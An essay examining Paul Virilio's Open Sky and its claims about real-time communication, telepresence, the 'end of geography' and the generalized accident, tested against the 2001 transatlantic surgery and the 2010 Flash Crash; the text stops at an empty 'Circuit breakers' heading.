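# Paul Virilio's Open Sky and the tyranny of real time

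## The book and its argument that delay gives time to think

*Open Sky* is a short book by Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French urbanist and theorist of speed. It came out in Paris in 1995 as *La Vitesse de libération*, and Verso published Julie Rose's English translation in August 1997. The book is about real-time communication, in which transmission and response happen with no noticeable delay. Virilio argues that live television, computer networks and remote control eliminate both distance and delay, and that people lose control of events as a result. He calls this condition the tyranny of real time.

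Virilio grew up in Nantes under German occupation and Allied bombing, and he called himself a child of the Blitzkrieg when John Armitage interviewed him for *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond* (1999). After the war, as David Hill recounts in *Speed and Pessimism* (2020), he trained in stained glass, worked with the painters Georges Braque and Henri Matisse, and studied under the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty at the Sorbonne. Phenomenology starts from experience as a person lives it. Virilio kept that starting point and held that a body knows a distance by the effort of crossing it. He turned to architecture and became director of the École Spéciale d'Architecture in 1973. From *Speed and Politics* (1977) onwards, he worked on the study of speed as a force in history and politics, which he named dromology, from the Greek *dromos*, a race.

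The French title, *Vitesse de libération*, is a pun. It is the ordinary term for escape velocity, the speed at which a body can leave the Earth for good without further propulsion, but it literally means "speed of liberation". John Kerrigan, in his review *When Eyesight is Fully Industrialised*, calls the title sardonic because the astronaut's emancipation is an illusion. Virilio himself writes in the chapter on grey ecology that the acceleration that freed people from their habitat is not the liberation they were waiting for, because it ends at a "wall" of real time, where a person who can reach everything through a screen stops moving altogether. The English title comes from the introduction, "Ciel ouvert". The reviewer for Metroactive joked that the nine chapters that follow say the same thing nine different ways.

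### The argument in five steps

Virilio compared his way of working to a staircase, and Hill quotes him as saying, "I jump a step to another idea without bothering with the development". Most of the material for his argument is in the first two chapters, "The Third Interval" and "The Perspective of Real Time". The account that follows fills in the step he left out.

1. Transport shortened distance. "The Third Interval" opens with the advertising slogans of the day: Concorde wipes out the Atlantic, and the Airbus shrinks France to a square an hour and a half across. Railways had begun the process in the nineteenth century. A traveller still had to set out and spend time on the way, however, so Virilio calls this a "restricted arrival".

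2. Transmission at the speed of light removes distance. Telecommunications, Virilio writes in the same opening passage, abolish all duration and all delay in the sending of messages and images. The result is a "general arrival", in which everything comes and nobody has to leave.

3. A third interval takes over from the intervals of space and time. An interval here is the gap in space or time between an event and the response to it. Virilio credits the two older intervals with the layout of fields and cities, and with the calendars and clocks that regulate social life. The third interval is a relation between events set by the speed of light, and he gives it the sign zero. Where it prevails, the old "tyranny of distances" yields to the tyranny of real time, and politics shrinks to an instant on which nobody has any grip.

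4. Delay had given people time to reflect. While news and replies travelled slowly, people could weigh an event before they answered it.

5. Without that time, response becomes a reflex or passes to machines.

Virilio states the points about transport, transmission and the third interval outright, but nowhere in the first six chapters of *Open Sky* does he write plainly that delay gave people time to think. He comes close several times. In "The Third Interval" he contrasts the real instant with the extended and "relatively controllable" time of history. In "The Perspective of Real Time" he says that people who lose the story of a journey also lose any possibility of interpretation, and he imagines a society of live broadcasting with neither future nor past. In a later chapter he asks how anyone can anticipate the future once history and geography no longer supply the basis for reflecting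 on it. All these passages are about people being unable to make sense of an event because they cannot place it in a before and an after, rather than about having too little time to decide.

The media theorist Lev Manovich discusses Virilio's argument about delay in *Distance and Aura*, an essay on Virilio's "Big Optics" of 1992. Virilio uses "Small Optics" to mean geometric optics, with near things, far things and a horizon behind them. Big Optics is the electronic transmission of images at the speed of light, for which near and far are the same. Manovich writes that Virilio mourns the vastness of natural space because it guaranteed a "time delay between events and our reactions", which allowed the critical reflection needed for a correct decision. Big Optics leads instead to "real time politics", which requires instant reactions. Manovich adds that only computers responding to each other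 could handle such politics efficiently.

The remark about reflection is best taken as Manovich's reconstruction of Virilio, though a fair one. Manovich gives no page for either remark. The one sentence he quotes from the 1992 essay, about the "derealization" of the Earth's horizon, recurs almost word for word in the chapter of *Open Sky* that is also called "Big Optics". The harm Virilio fears there is claustrophobia, with humanity shut in for lack of a horizon. Virilio does write that computers have replaced human memory and consciousness, as machine tools once replaced muscle, and that artificial intelligence will come next. He also says that strategists who can no longer tell attack from defence fall back on pre-emptive action. Douglas Kellner, in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, finds a similar thought elsewhere in Virilio's work, that when politics runs through media and information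 circuits, the time for deliberation and consensus disappears.

Even so, the reconstruction conflates the time news takes to arrive with the time between its arrival and the deadline for a response. Only the second is time to think. A governor who learned of a rebellion three weeks late had no extra time to consider it, while a harbour master who receives a storm warning by telegraph gains hours to respond. Slow mail did sometimes give people longer to think, since a minister whose reply could not leave before the next boat could redraft it until then. But faster transmission reduces thinking time only where it also brings the deadline forward, for instance because a rival has the same news and can act on it, or because the threat moves as fast as the warning. Virilio never states this condition, and whether it holds is an empirical question whose answer varies by setting.

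### Grey ecology and the generalized accident

Virilio builds two further concepts on the loss of intervals. The first is grey ecology, a concern for the loss of distance and human scale that he wants to add to green ecology. He says environmentalists study the pollution of air, water and living things but overlook the pollution of distance, which he calls "dromospheric". He uses the French word *grandeur-nature*, "life-size", to argue that people inhabit the world's dimensions as well as its substances. The colour comes from the novelist Paul Morand's remark that speed kills colour, because a gyroscope looks grey when it spins fast. Grey ecology would cover the neighbours people stop seeing as well as the landscapes they stop crossing. Virilio argues that bringing the distant close pushes away those who are physically near, which is one of the few claims in the book that a survey could test.

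Virilio's other concept is the generalized accident, a failure that strikes everywhere at once. He argues that inventing the ship also meant inventing the shipwreck, and that inventing the train meant inventing the derailment. Those accidents happened in one place, to the people who were there, but he expects a generalized accident once networks join everyone in a single world time. His model is the fallout from the Chernobyl reactor in 1986, which drifted across a continent, and his other regular example is automated stock markets. In the interview with Armitage he also uses the term "integral accident" and forecasts that such an event, ecological in kind, will end technical modernity. It is plausible that tightly connected systems spread failures, and engineers worry about this too, since gaps between places also help stop breakdowns from spreading. But this doesn't show that all technologies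 together are heading for one accident, so his forecast goes well beyond his reasoning.

### Speed against representative democracy

In "Speed and Information: Cyberspace Alarm!", an August 1995 article for *Le Monde diplomatique* (excerpted in Elon University's database of predictions), Virilio concluded that the dictatorship of speed "will increasingly clash with representative democracy". Essayists were then announcing that an "opinion democracy" would replace the democracy of political parties. Virilio saw this talk as a sign of lost political bearings, and expected the new technology to hasten an age ruled by audience figures and opinion polls. His example was Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian television magnate, whose March 1994 victory he called a "media-coup". *Open Sky* also mentions Berlusconi's party, in a footnote to the claim that the citizen, whose rights depend on belonging to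 a place, will soon give way to the "contemporary", who merely shares a moment with everybody else.

Berlusconi is an awkward example for this thesis. He won within about two months of entering politics, and his channels helped him. But he won an ordinary election, and he resigned by the end of 1994 after an allied party withdrew its support. Coalition politics had therefore already removed him from office when Virilio's article appeared. The case also has as much to do with who owned the channels as with how fast the signal travelled. Another passage of the article, also in the Elon University collection, is closer to Virilio's own theory. In it he says that the problem is interactivity, not computer science. He singles out the American politicians Ross Perot and Newt Gingrich, who were talking of "virtual democracy", and sees in their plans the outline of cybernetics turned into social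 policy. Instant voting from home would remove the pause between a proposal and a decision, which a successful television campaign does not do.

Kellner mainly objects that Virilio is one-sided and technophobic, a fault he traces to Virilio's habit of judging every machine by the weapons he studied first. Kellner points out that computers had changed from centralized machines controlled by large organizations into small personal ones, and that the internet was opening public debate to people whom the state and the big broadcasters had kept out. He describes technology as something that governments and corporations struggle with citizens' groups to control. Virilio leaves that struggle out, so he laments the technology without offering a politics.

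Kellner overstates his case when he writes that Virilio nowhere speaks of putting technology to good use. In a sentence from the August 1995 article, preserved by Elon University, Virilio allows that the new communication technologies can further democracy, but only if people oppose from the start the "caricature of global society" that multinational corporations are preparing. He does not explain how they should oppose it, so the charge that he offers no politics still stands. Verso's description of *Open Sky* mentions a "call for revolt", but the book gives little guidance on how to carry one out.

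Hill defends Virilio's one-sidedness as a method. Virilio compared himself to an art critic of technology whose job is to find fault, and he exaggerated on purpose so that readers would face the worst and reject it. This is a reasonable account of the tone, but a worst case drawn for effect is not evidence of what will happen. The more important reply to Kellner is that a network can give many more people a voice and still leave all of them with less time to consider what they say. His examples of wider participation, however good, therefore do not address the claim about delay.

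### Whether the argument needs the physics

Kerrigan warns readers that Virilio mixes his insights with speculative claims about physics. The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont were much harsher. In a chapter on Virilio in *Impostures intellectuelles* (1997), their book on French theorists' misuse of scientific terms, they accuse him of confusing speed with acceleration and of presenting a commonplace about telecommunications as a finding of relativity theory.

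The text supports the critics of Virilio's physics. In "The Third Interval" he wrongly says that physicists call acceleration and deceleration positive and negative speeds. His introduction to *Open Sky*, which Verso put online in 2018, refers to "an acceleration limited to 300,000 kilometres a second", but that figure is a speed. The French introduction also gives the wrong figure for escape velocity, the "speed of liberation" of the book's French title. It gives 28,000 kilometres an hour, which is the speed of a low orbit. Thirty pages later Virilio gives the correct figure of 11.2 kilometres a second, or about 40,000 kilometres an hour. The English version of the introduction adds the word "orbital".

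The third interval needs a closer look, because so much of the vocabulary rests on it. In special relativity, two events separated by a time Δt and a distance Δx have an interval *s* between them, with

s² = (cΔt)² − (Δx)²

where *c* is the speed of light. If s² is positive, something slower than light can get from one event to the other. If it is negative, nothing can. If it is zero, only a signal moving at the speed of light connects them. Virilio takes over these signs exactly: positive for time, negative for space, zero for light. But they sort pairs of events, and all three sorts have always existed. Sunlight falling on a field joins two events by a zero interval, and did so before there was anyone to plough. No third kind of interval arrived with the telephone to displace the others.

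A signal can have a zero interval and still take hours to arrive, as Virilio's own example shows. In the "Big Optics" chapter he describes the space probe Pioneer 10, then about eight billion kilometres away, whose signals took about seven and a half hours to reach the Earth. The interval between sending and receiving was still zero. A telephone call feels immediate because the Earth is small. Light needs less than a tenth of a second to travel halfway around it, and people barely notice so short a gap.

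The idea that time is a kind of matter gives the argument even weaker support. Virilio takes it in the introduction from Alexander Abian, a mathematician in Iowa, and asks what space can be if time is matter. The idea is not part of established physics, and the later chapters do not depend on it. Virilio himself calls the introduction "eminently probabilist".

Armitage gave Virilio a chance to explain himself by asking about relativity in general, though he did not mention Sokal and Bricmont. Virilio answered that nobody can study acceleration without relativity, and that people live it through mobile phones, live television and air travel. He meant "Not the physicists' relativity, but our relativity", the relativity of lived lives. This is a coherent position for a pupil of Merleau-Ponty. It is harder to reconcile with Open Sky, where he repeatedly tells readers to listen to the physicist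 and then quotes one. The quotations include a sentence from quantum mechanics about observables that commute, which he applies to real-time networks.

The argument still works without the physics. Its steps about transport and transmission stay the same if the third interval is replaced with the fact that signals now cross the Earth faster than people can notice. But Virilio moves from the speed of light as an absolute limit to the tyranny of real time as an absolute condition, and only the borrowed physics makes that conclusion seem necessary. People and institutions decide how soon they must answer a signal, even one that arrives in a tenth of a second.

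### Whether distance is natural

Manovich raises a different doubt by comparing Virilio with the German critic Walter Benjamin. In "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction" (1936), Benjamin described the "aura" of a thing as the appearance of a distance, however close the thing may be, and gave the example of watching a mountain range on a summer afternoon. In his account, a painter respects that distance, while a cameraman cuts into reality like a surgeon, and close-ups bring everything equally near. Manovich observes that both writers equate nature with the distance between observer and observed, and that both blame a new technology for destroying it. Benjamin blamed film, but half a century later Virilio groups film with painting and the naked eye on the side of nature and blames telecommunication.

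If the boundary can move that far in two generations, "natural" may be little more than a name for the technology a writer grew up with. Two points weaken this objection. *Open Sky* draws the boundary less neatly than the earlier essay does in Manovich's summary. In "The Perspective of Real Time", Virilio finds the new time of light already present in the first photographic plates, so he treats photography and film partly as forerunners of the live screen. Manovich also grants that one difference between film and telecommunication may be radical. A film shows a distant place, whereas telepresence (seeing, hearing or acting in a distant place through live transmission) lets the viewer change something there.

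The comparison undermines Virilio's nostalgia more than it undermines the case for delay. Grey ecology depends on some natural measure of distance, because without one it has nothing to conserve. But a delay doesn't have to be natural to give people time to think. A court's notice period and a second reading in parliament are pure convention, and they hold back a decision as well as an ocean did. Virilio comes close to this idea in "The Perspective of Real Time", when he asks how long it will be before the law sets a speed limit to protect "distances of time" and not just to prevent road accidents, but he poses the question as a provocation and doesn't pursue it.

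## Telepresence and the "end of geography"

Television and the telephone carry sights and sounds over a distance. Telepresence also lets people act at a distance, and Virilio treats this addition as decisive. In "The Third Interval" he says it makes a third interval necessary. Someone who only watches a faraway room is still in one place, but if they can also pick up a cup in it, they are, in his phrase, "here and elsewhere at the same time".

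### The glove, the suit and the motionless body

Virilio's examples come from the virtual-reality laboratories of the early 1990s. A DataGlove sends the hand's movements to a computer through sensors, and a DataSuit does the same for the whole body. He mentions Teletact, a glove then new on the market that also gave the wearer a sense of touch, and he expected a full suit to follow that would let the whole body feel a distant impact. At NASA, Scott Fisher was working on a suit that would let an operator on Earth control a robot double on Mars. Johnson's Metroactive review, *Science Friction*, quotes a passage in which Virilio lists the glove and the suit with the mobile phone and the Walkman as "communications prostheses".

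Virilio argues that this reach makes people still. After the moving vehicles of the nineteenth century, the late twentieth produced a "static vehicle", a seat from which a person receives the world. Stevenson (2006), in *Technological Citizenship*, compares the home in this account to a cockpit whose occupant never has to leave. The body makes only small gestures, such as pressing the buttons of a remote control.

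Virilio's model is a paralysed person who runs a home by remote control, and he calls this a "catastrophic figure" of individuality. The comparison is unfortunate, because a device that lets a tetraplegic woman open her own front door gives her a new ability and did not cause her paralysis. Virilio affirms that disabled people have a right to live as others do, but he worries that healthy people will equip themselves in the same way and choose to stop moving.

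Virilio expects this because of a "law of least effort". Nobody takes the stairs when there is a lift or an escalator beside them, he says, and people would likewise rather send an electrical pulse than carry a letter. The law fits errands, where the journey is only a means to an end, but not the many journeys in *Open Sky* that people make for their own sake. Some people evidently seek out effort as machines make it unnecessary. Virilio quotes Gérard d'Aboville, who rowed across the Pacific, and remarks that more people are taking up bungee jumping and base jumping.

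A screen does not always remove effort, either. Armitage (2022), in *New Media, The Information Bomb, and The Overexposed City*, describes Jeffrey Shaw's installation *The Legible City*, in which a museum visitor pedals a fixed bicycle to move through a projected city whose buildings are giant letters. *Embodied Virtuality* argues against Virilio that perception through a device is still the perception of a body. Sitting at a screen is a bodily activity with its own strains and habits, so "loss of the body" is too strong a description.

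Virilio also uses the example of the astronaut Michael Collins, who orbited the Moon in 1969 while his two companions walked on it. In the passage that Kerrigan quotes, Collins feels "both present and absent at the same time", on the Earth and on the Moon. But Collins had travelled about 380,000 km to reach lunar orbit, so his case is one of transport. It suggests that a person can lose the sense of being somewhere without any telepresence.

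### Transport, transmission, transplantation

In the chapter "The Law of Proximity", Virilio divides the history of technology into three revolutions. The first was the transport revolution of the nineteenth century, with the railway and then the car and the aeroplane. The second was the transmission revolution of the twentieth, with radio and video. The third, which he says is "secretly gearing up" in laboratories, is the transplantation revolution. It includes liver and heart transplants, as well as implants more capable than the pacemaker and tiny motors that would replace a failing organ or improve a healthy one.

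The distance between person and machine shrinks at each step of the sequence. People first walked beside an ox, then sat in a carriage, then wore a telephone, and would soon swallow the device. Virilio opens the chapter with a Toyota executive who admires the mosquito for its sensors and microscopic saw, and who promises micro-robots that will explore the human body. Once such a machine is inside a person, others can read or control it from outside, and the body becomes the last territory to receive infrastructure, as land received roads and cables.

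Phillips (2020), in *The Museum of Light and the Epoch of Disappearance*, uses this material to defend Virilio against Kellner's charge of technophobia. He quotes a joke from *Open Sky* that the pacemaker points the way to "emotional prostheses", with physics trying to catch up with chemistry in supplying stimulants. Phillips finds the joke less far-fetched now, and argues that smartwatches and other body monitors, which people buy to take charge of their health, can displace the responsible person they are meant to support.

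The argument about real time applies only partly to the third revolution. A liver transplant doesn't depend on signals sent at the speed of light, though an implant that a clinic can query remotely does, and so does the worry about who controls it. The pacemaker raises a different difficulty, because it responds within a heartbeat without any decision by its owner. No owner would want it to wait, since the timing of a heartbeat isn't something to deliberate about, and delay is valuable only when there is something to deliberate about.

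### The arithmetic of delay

How close telepresence comes to being instantaneous depends on the length of the path and on what carries the signal. The delay one way is

t = d / v

where *d* is the length of the path and *v* the speed of the signal. Light travels at about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in glass fibre. An operator who acts at a distance has to wait for the signal to go out and for the picture to come back, so the relevant delay is at least twice *t*.

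| Path | One way | There and back |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 km of fibre, roughly an Atlantic crossing | 35 milliseconds | 70 milliseconds |
| 17,000 km in a vacuum, roughly London to Sydney | 57 milliseconds | 113 milliseconds |
| 17,000 km of fibre | 85 milliseconds | 170 milliseconds |
| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Earth to Mars, nearest to farthest | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |

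A signal can travel from London to Sydney and back in about 170 milliseconds, less than the roughly 200 milliseconds a person takes to react to something seen. People can hold a conversation with that delay, but two musicians would struggle to keep time with each other at much shorter delays. Whether a link works in "real time" therefore depends on the task as well as the transmission delay.

The Mars robot fails by this measure. Virilio says that NASA's suit would make a person present here and there at the same time, "whatever the distance". But an operator who saw the robot walking towards a cliff would be seeing an image at least three minutes old, and an order to stop would take at least three more minutes to arrive. The old interval returns at planetary distances, so the robot must be able to watch its own footing and decide when to stop.

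Virilio knows that the interval never reaches zero. He calls the speed of light "absolute but finite" in his introduction, and in "Big Optics" he adds that an "irreducible" gap remains even in real-time exchange, so that acting at a distance never becomes the same as acting on the spot. The book's larger statements about the abolition of all delay ignore these concessions. The gap matters in practice because a delay too short for people to notice can be long for a machine. A processor that completes a billion steps a second completes 85 million of them while a signal crosses 17,000 km of fibre, which is why some traders pay to put their computers beside an exchange.

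### An operation across the Atlantic

Surgery is a good test of telepresence because the action is delicate and a poor decision can injure someone. On 7 September 2001, the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux sat at a console in New York and removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. A dedicated fibre-optic line carried his hand movements to a surgical robot called Zeus and carried back the picture from a camera inside the patient. The round trip was more than 14,000 km, and Marescaux saw each movement on his screen an average of 155 milliseconds after he made it. His team had put the longest safe delay at about 330 milliseconds. The operation took 54 minutes, and the patient recovered without complications.

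Light in fibre takes 70 milliseconds to travel 14,000 km, so more than half of the delay came from the equipment, mainly from coding and decoding the video. Engineers can shorten that part, but shortening the rest would require a straighter cable or a faster medium.

Marescaux could not feel the resistance of tissue through Zeus, a limitation of the robot that would have been the same at a console in the next room. The distance did prevent him from walking over to the table if the line failed. Surgeons in Strasbourg stood ready to step in, so the operation needed local as well as remote skill.

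A delay of 155 milliseconds disturbs a surgeon's hand-eye coordination, but the surgeon can compensate by moving more slowly. The delay barely reduces the time to think, because a surgeon in doubt can hold the instruments still and look again. If an artery bleeds, the rate of blood loss sets the deadline, whether the surgeon is in the room or on another continent. A remote surgeon has slightly more delay to cope with than one at the bedside, but can operate hours sooner than one who would have to catch a plane.

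Virilio argues that acting in real time leaves no time for reflection. The team in this operation still had time to reflect, because the faster link did not require them to decide sooner. But one planned operation by a rehearsed team cannot show how well people decide over a poor connection or in an emergency, although surgeons have since operated between continents over longer distances.

### Where the phrase "end of geography" comes from

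Commentators often attach the slogan "the end of geography" to Virilio, who took it up after O'Brien (1992) had applied it to finance. In *Global Financial Integration: The End of Geography*, a Chatham House paper, O'Brien expected location to matter much less in finance than it had. Virilio gave the phrase a wider meaning. In an August 1997 article in *Le Monde diplomatique*, he asked whether the world was seeing the end of history or the end of geography, and he returned to the theme in *La bombe informatique* (1998), translated as *The Information Bomb*.

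In the first five chapters of *Open Sky*, Virilio writes of "geographical death", the end of the external world, and a geography that has declined into an abstract science of space, but he does not use the phrase "end of geography". The idea is older than the book. Armitage quotes a 1984 essay, "The Overexposed City", in which Virilio says that with computer terminals and video monitors, distinctions of here and there "no longer mean anything".

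O'Brien's and Virilio's claims need different evidence. Economists can measure a bank's freedom to book a loan in one country or another, which depends on regulation and cost. Virilio is mostly describing how large the world feels to the people in it, and it can feel small even to someone who is unable to get a visa.

### Networks with places in them

The Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells rejects the idea that space will disappear. He calls the spatial form of the network economy the "space of flows", meaning the material arrangements that allow people to act together at the same time without being in the same place. It consists of cables, transport lines and the sites where they meet. He argues that networks connect some places closely and bypass others, so a city's position depends on its connections as well as its distance from other cities.

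Stevenson shows how harsh this reorganization can be. Castells writes of "black holes" in the informational economy, regions and districts in both rich and poor countries that capital and communication bypass. He also reports that the income ratio between the richest and poorest fifths of the world rose from 30 to 1 in 1960 to 78 to 1 in 1994. These figures make it hard to believe that where a person is born had stopped mattering, though they do not show that networks caused the change.

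Virilio's own examples fit Castells's account better than they fit the end of geography. In the chapter on continental drift, he describes a French clothing manufacturer that moved part of its production to Portugal in 1988, where a worker earned 1,700 francs against 7,000 in France. When Portuguese wages rose by 15 per cent, the firm went to Morocco, then turned to clothes from Bangladesh through Korea, and in 1993 found workshops in Vietnam that paid two francs an hour. Virilio presents this as a case of places becoming less important, but the firm moved each time because one place differed from another, and cheap transport and communication let it exploit the difference.

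He also emphasizes IBM's January 1994 announcement that it would give up its headquarters near New York, which he describes as moving out in order to go nowhere. In 1997, IBM opened a new headquarters in Armonk, the same suburb as the old one.

Virilio expects society to split between those who live in the real time of a "world city" and those who survive in the real space of local cities, without jobs or decent housing. Here he agrees with Castells, whose idea of black holes is similar. Such a split counts against the "end of geography", because distance could not strand people if it no longer shaped what they can do.

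### The distant person and the neighbour

Virilio's claim that bringing the distant close pushes neighbours away relies on the French word *prochain*, which means both "near" and the neighbour whom the Bible commands people to love. He asks whether people will have to love the distant person as themselves instead. Friends and relatives also recede "proportionally", he says, until they become strangers or even enemies. He extends the idea to cybersex, which he imagines as a universal contraceptive that would affect the birth rate. In the 1995 article that Elon University excerpts, he applies the idea to politics, arguing that when global time dominates the time of cities and neighbourhoods, relations among citizens change too.

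"Proportionally" implies that closeness is a fixed quantity, so that giving more to one person leaves less for another. Time does work this way, since an evening spent online can't be spent with a neighbour. But people also telephone their neighbours. And a relative who has emigrated may still be close to the family, so a call that takes time away from neighbours may also keep a family together. Virilio gives no evidence about which effect is larger.

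Stevenson thinks that Virilio describes a real pressure on everyday life, one that Castells, who focuses on networks and movements, says little about. But he agrees with Kellner that Virilio is one-sided, and he detects in Virilio a wish for a less technological society. The environmental campaigners who interest Castells are a counterexample to Virilio. They organize locally, often against toxic waste near their homes, and use the internet to publicize their cause and reach allies elsewhere, so contact with distant people helps them defend their neighbourhood.

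Virilio's remedy is to "regain contact" through face-to-face politics in the city. Stevenson also cares about local participation but doubts that it is enough, since a town cannot regulate global finance or cross-border pollution. He argues that European and global institutions should work alongside local ones. People who live far apart can hardly run the larger institutions without communicating at a distance.

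## Automated trading and the Flash Crash of 2010

Virilio took several of his examples of accidents from finance, where O'Brien had first announced the end of geography. In "The Third Interval", he blames the acceleration of economic disorder on instant automatic pricing and "Program Trading", in which computers buy and sell whole baskets of shares. He cites the "computer crash" of October 1987 and another that markets narrowly avoided in October 1989.

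Virilio had grounds for citing the crash of 1987. On 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 per cent, and investors using a strategy called portfolio insurance deepened the fall, because their rule was to sell more as prices dropped. But some of that day's panic came from delay. The New York Stock Exchange's printers and ticker fell far behind the volume of orders, and many people sold without knowing the current price.

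Virilio goes further in a later interview with Armitage, *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, where he compares the global accident to what stock-exchange people call "systemic risk", the danger that one failure brings down others. His example is the Asian financial crisis, which he says automated trading programs sparked. He gives no evidence, and the history of the crisis contradicts him. It began in July 1997, when Thailand ran short of foreign reserves and gave up the baht's fixed exchange rate. Thai banks and companies had borrowed heavily in dollars and struggled to repay once the baht fell. Foreign lenders then quickly pulled out of neighbouring countries, but bankers and fund managers made those decisions.

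In October 2008, a month after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, Virilio told *Le Monde* that the crash was the perfect "integral accident". Armitage (2008) circulated an English translation in *Paul Virilio on the Financial Crisis*. In another conversation, Mercier and Virilio agreed that the system had accelerated into a buffer, and Virilio forecast a credit-card crash and a great breakdown of the internet. The Flash Crash, eighteen months later, was a better test of his ideas because it happened at machine speed.

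### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about twenty minutes, in what traders call the Flash Crash. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in which the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their final findings on 30 September 2010. According to the extracts in TraderPlanet, the main indices were already more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes.

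Worries about Greek debt had unsettled the market all day. At 2.32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further losses. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The official report does not name the investor, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) gives the widely reported name, Waddell & Reed of Kansas. It also reports the firm's reply that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract and had not meant to disrupt the market.

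The firm could have sold the contracts as one block or had a person manage the sale, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out. Instead, it used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the firm had sold a similar quantity partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes for the same number on May 6.

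High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They try to hold very little, so from about 2.41 they began to sell what they had bought. By 2.44 the price was down about 3 per cent. Then they traded mostly with each other. According to the official findings reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in the fourteen seconds from 2.45:13, about 49 per cent of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The investigators call this a "hot potato" effect. It raised the volume, which the selling program was set to use as a guide to how much the market could absorb, even though real demand had almost gone. At the worst point, bids for E-minis came to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

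Duffy (2010), the CME's chairman, told the Senate that the last drop, of 12.75 points, happened in about half a second with sales of only 1,100 contracts. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Trading resumed at about 1,056.5 points, and according to CME Group the price then rose by more than 40 points.

Shares in New York kept falling. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, explains in the London Review of Books that the trouble had spread through arbitrage programs, which profit from price gaps between markets and had been buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many firms' systems shut down automatically when prices moved abnormally, and elsewhere staff pressed a stop button. For some companies the only prices left were "stub quotes", absurd prices that official market makers posted because the rules obliged them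 to quote something. Shares in the consultancy Accenture sold for one cent, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's for $99,999.99. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and finished the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

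### Why five seconds could help

Alison Crosthwait of Instinet, an electronic trading venue, wrote on a trade forum that the five-second pause gave participants "ample time" to consider their positions. MacKenzie, who remarks that he needs five seconds to blow his nose, is unsettled that nobody on the forum disagreed.

Five seconds is many times longer than a person needs to react. Someone already watching the screen could see that the price was low and place an order, but nobody could find out in that time why it had fallen. Some traders told the investigators that they feared a catastrophe they had not heard about, which takes longer than five seconds to rule out. The regulators needed almost five months to explain the crash.

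The pause also worked in a way that required no thought. While it lasted, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). In continuous trading, each sale uses up the best remaining bid, and the next seller gets a lower price. That lower price can trigger stop-loss orders, instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. During the halt, the price could not fall and trigger more of these orders, and high-frequency traders acquired no new contracts that they had to pass on. Slower buyers also had time to add bids. Those bids could come from people or programs, so the recovery is weak evidence that anyone used the pause to reflect.

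Events in the share market support this reading. Firms there could halt their own trading and take as long as they liked to think, but each firm that withdrew also removed its bids, which left the remaining sellers worse off. The CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, so nobody lost a trade to a rival by waiting.

MacKenzie finds a more general explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow thinks systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are inherently dangerous. People need time to work out what has gone wrong in a complex system, and they do not have it when each part acts on the next with little slack. MacKenzie concedes that nobody has tested the theory very systematically, but it is more precise than Virilio's generalized accident because it gives criteria for which connected systems are dangerous. American share trading, then spread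 over some fifty venues that programs and regulations tied together, plausibly met them.

### How far high-frequency traders were to blame

According to the official report, the large sell order triggered the crash. The market-data analyst Eric Scott Hunsader examined 6,483 of Waddell & Reed's trades and disagreed. As the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles reports in *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms*, Hunsader argued that the firm's orders waited passively for buyers, and that the bids vanished because high-frequency traders dumped their holdings to avoid losses.

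One detail of the official account gives this some support. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while the price was rising, so a large automated sale was not enough by itself to push the market down.

In *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) compared every E-mini trade on 6 May with those of the three previous days. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, and conclude that these traders did not cause the crash. But the same trading pattern can be harmless on most days and still do damage on a day of heavy selling. Firms that hold a few thousand contracts for a few seconds can absorb a small mismatch between buyers and sellers, but not 75,000 contracts, and by passing these to one another they make the market look busier than it is.

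In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. As Encyclopedia.pub recounts, he had placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel. This is called spoofing, and it makes supply look larger than it is. He later pleaded guilty to two counts. His orders added to the selling pressure that day, but he had switched off his main spoofing program about five minutes before the steepest fall, so he can hardly have been the sole cause.

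Hayles describes a slower runaway price, which helps separate the effects of automation from those of speed. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using pricing programs for a book about flies. One program set its price at 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first's. Each round raised the price by about 27 per cent, until the book cost more than $23 million. The sellers had days to notice, but neither was looking. A slower market would have helped on 6 May only if someone had been watching and had the power to step in.

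### Circuit breakers

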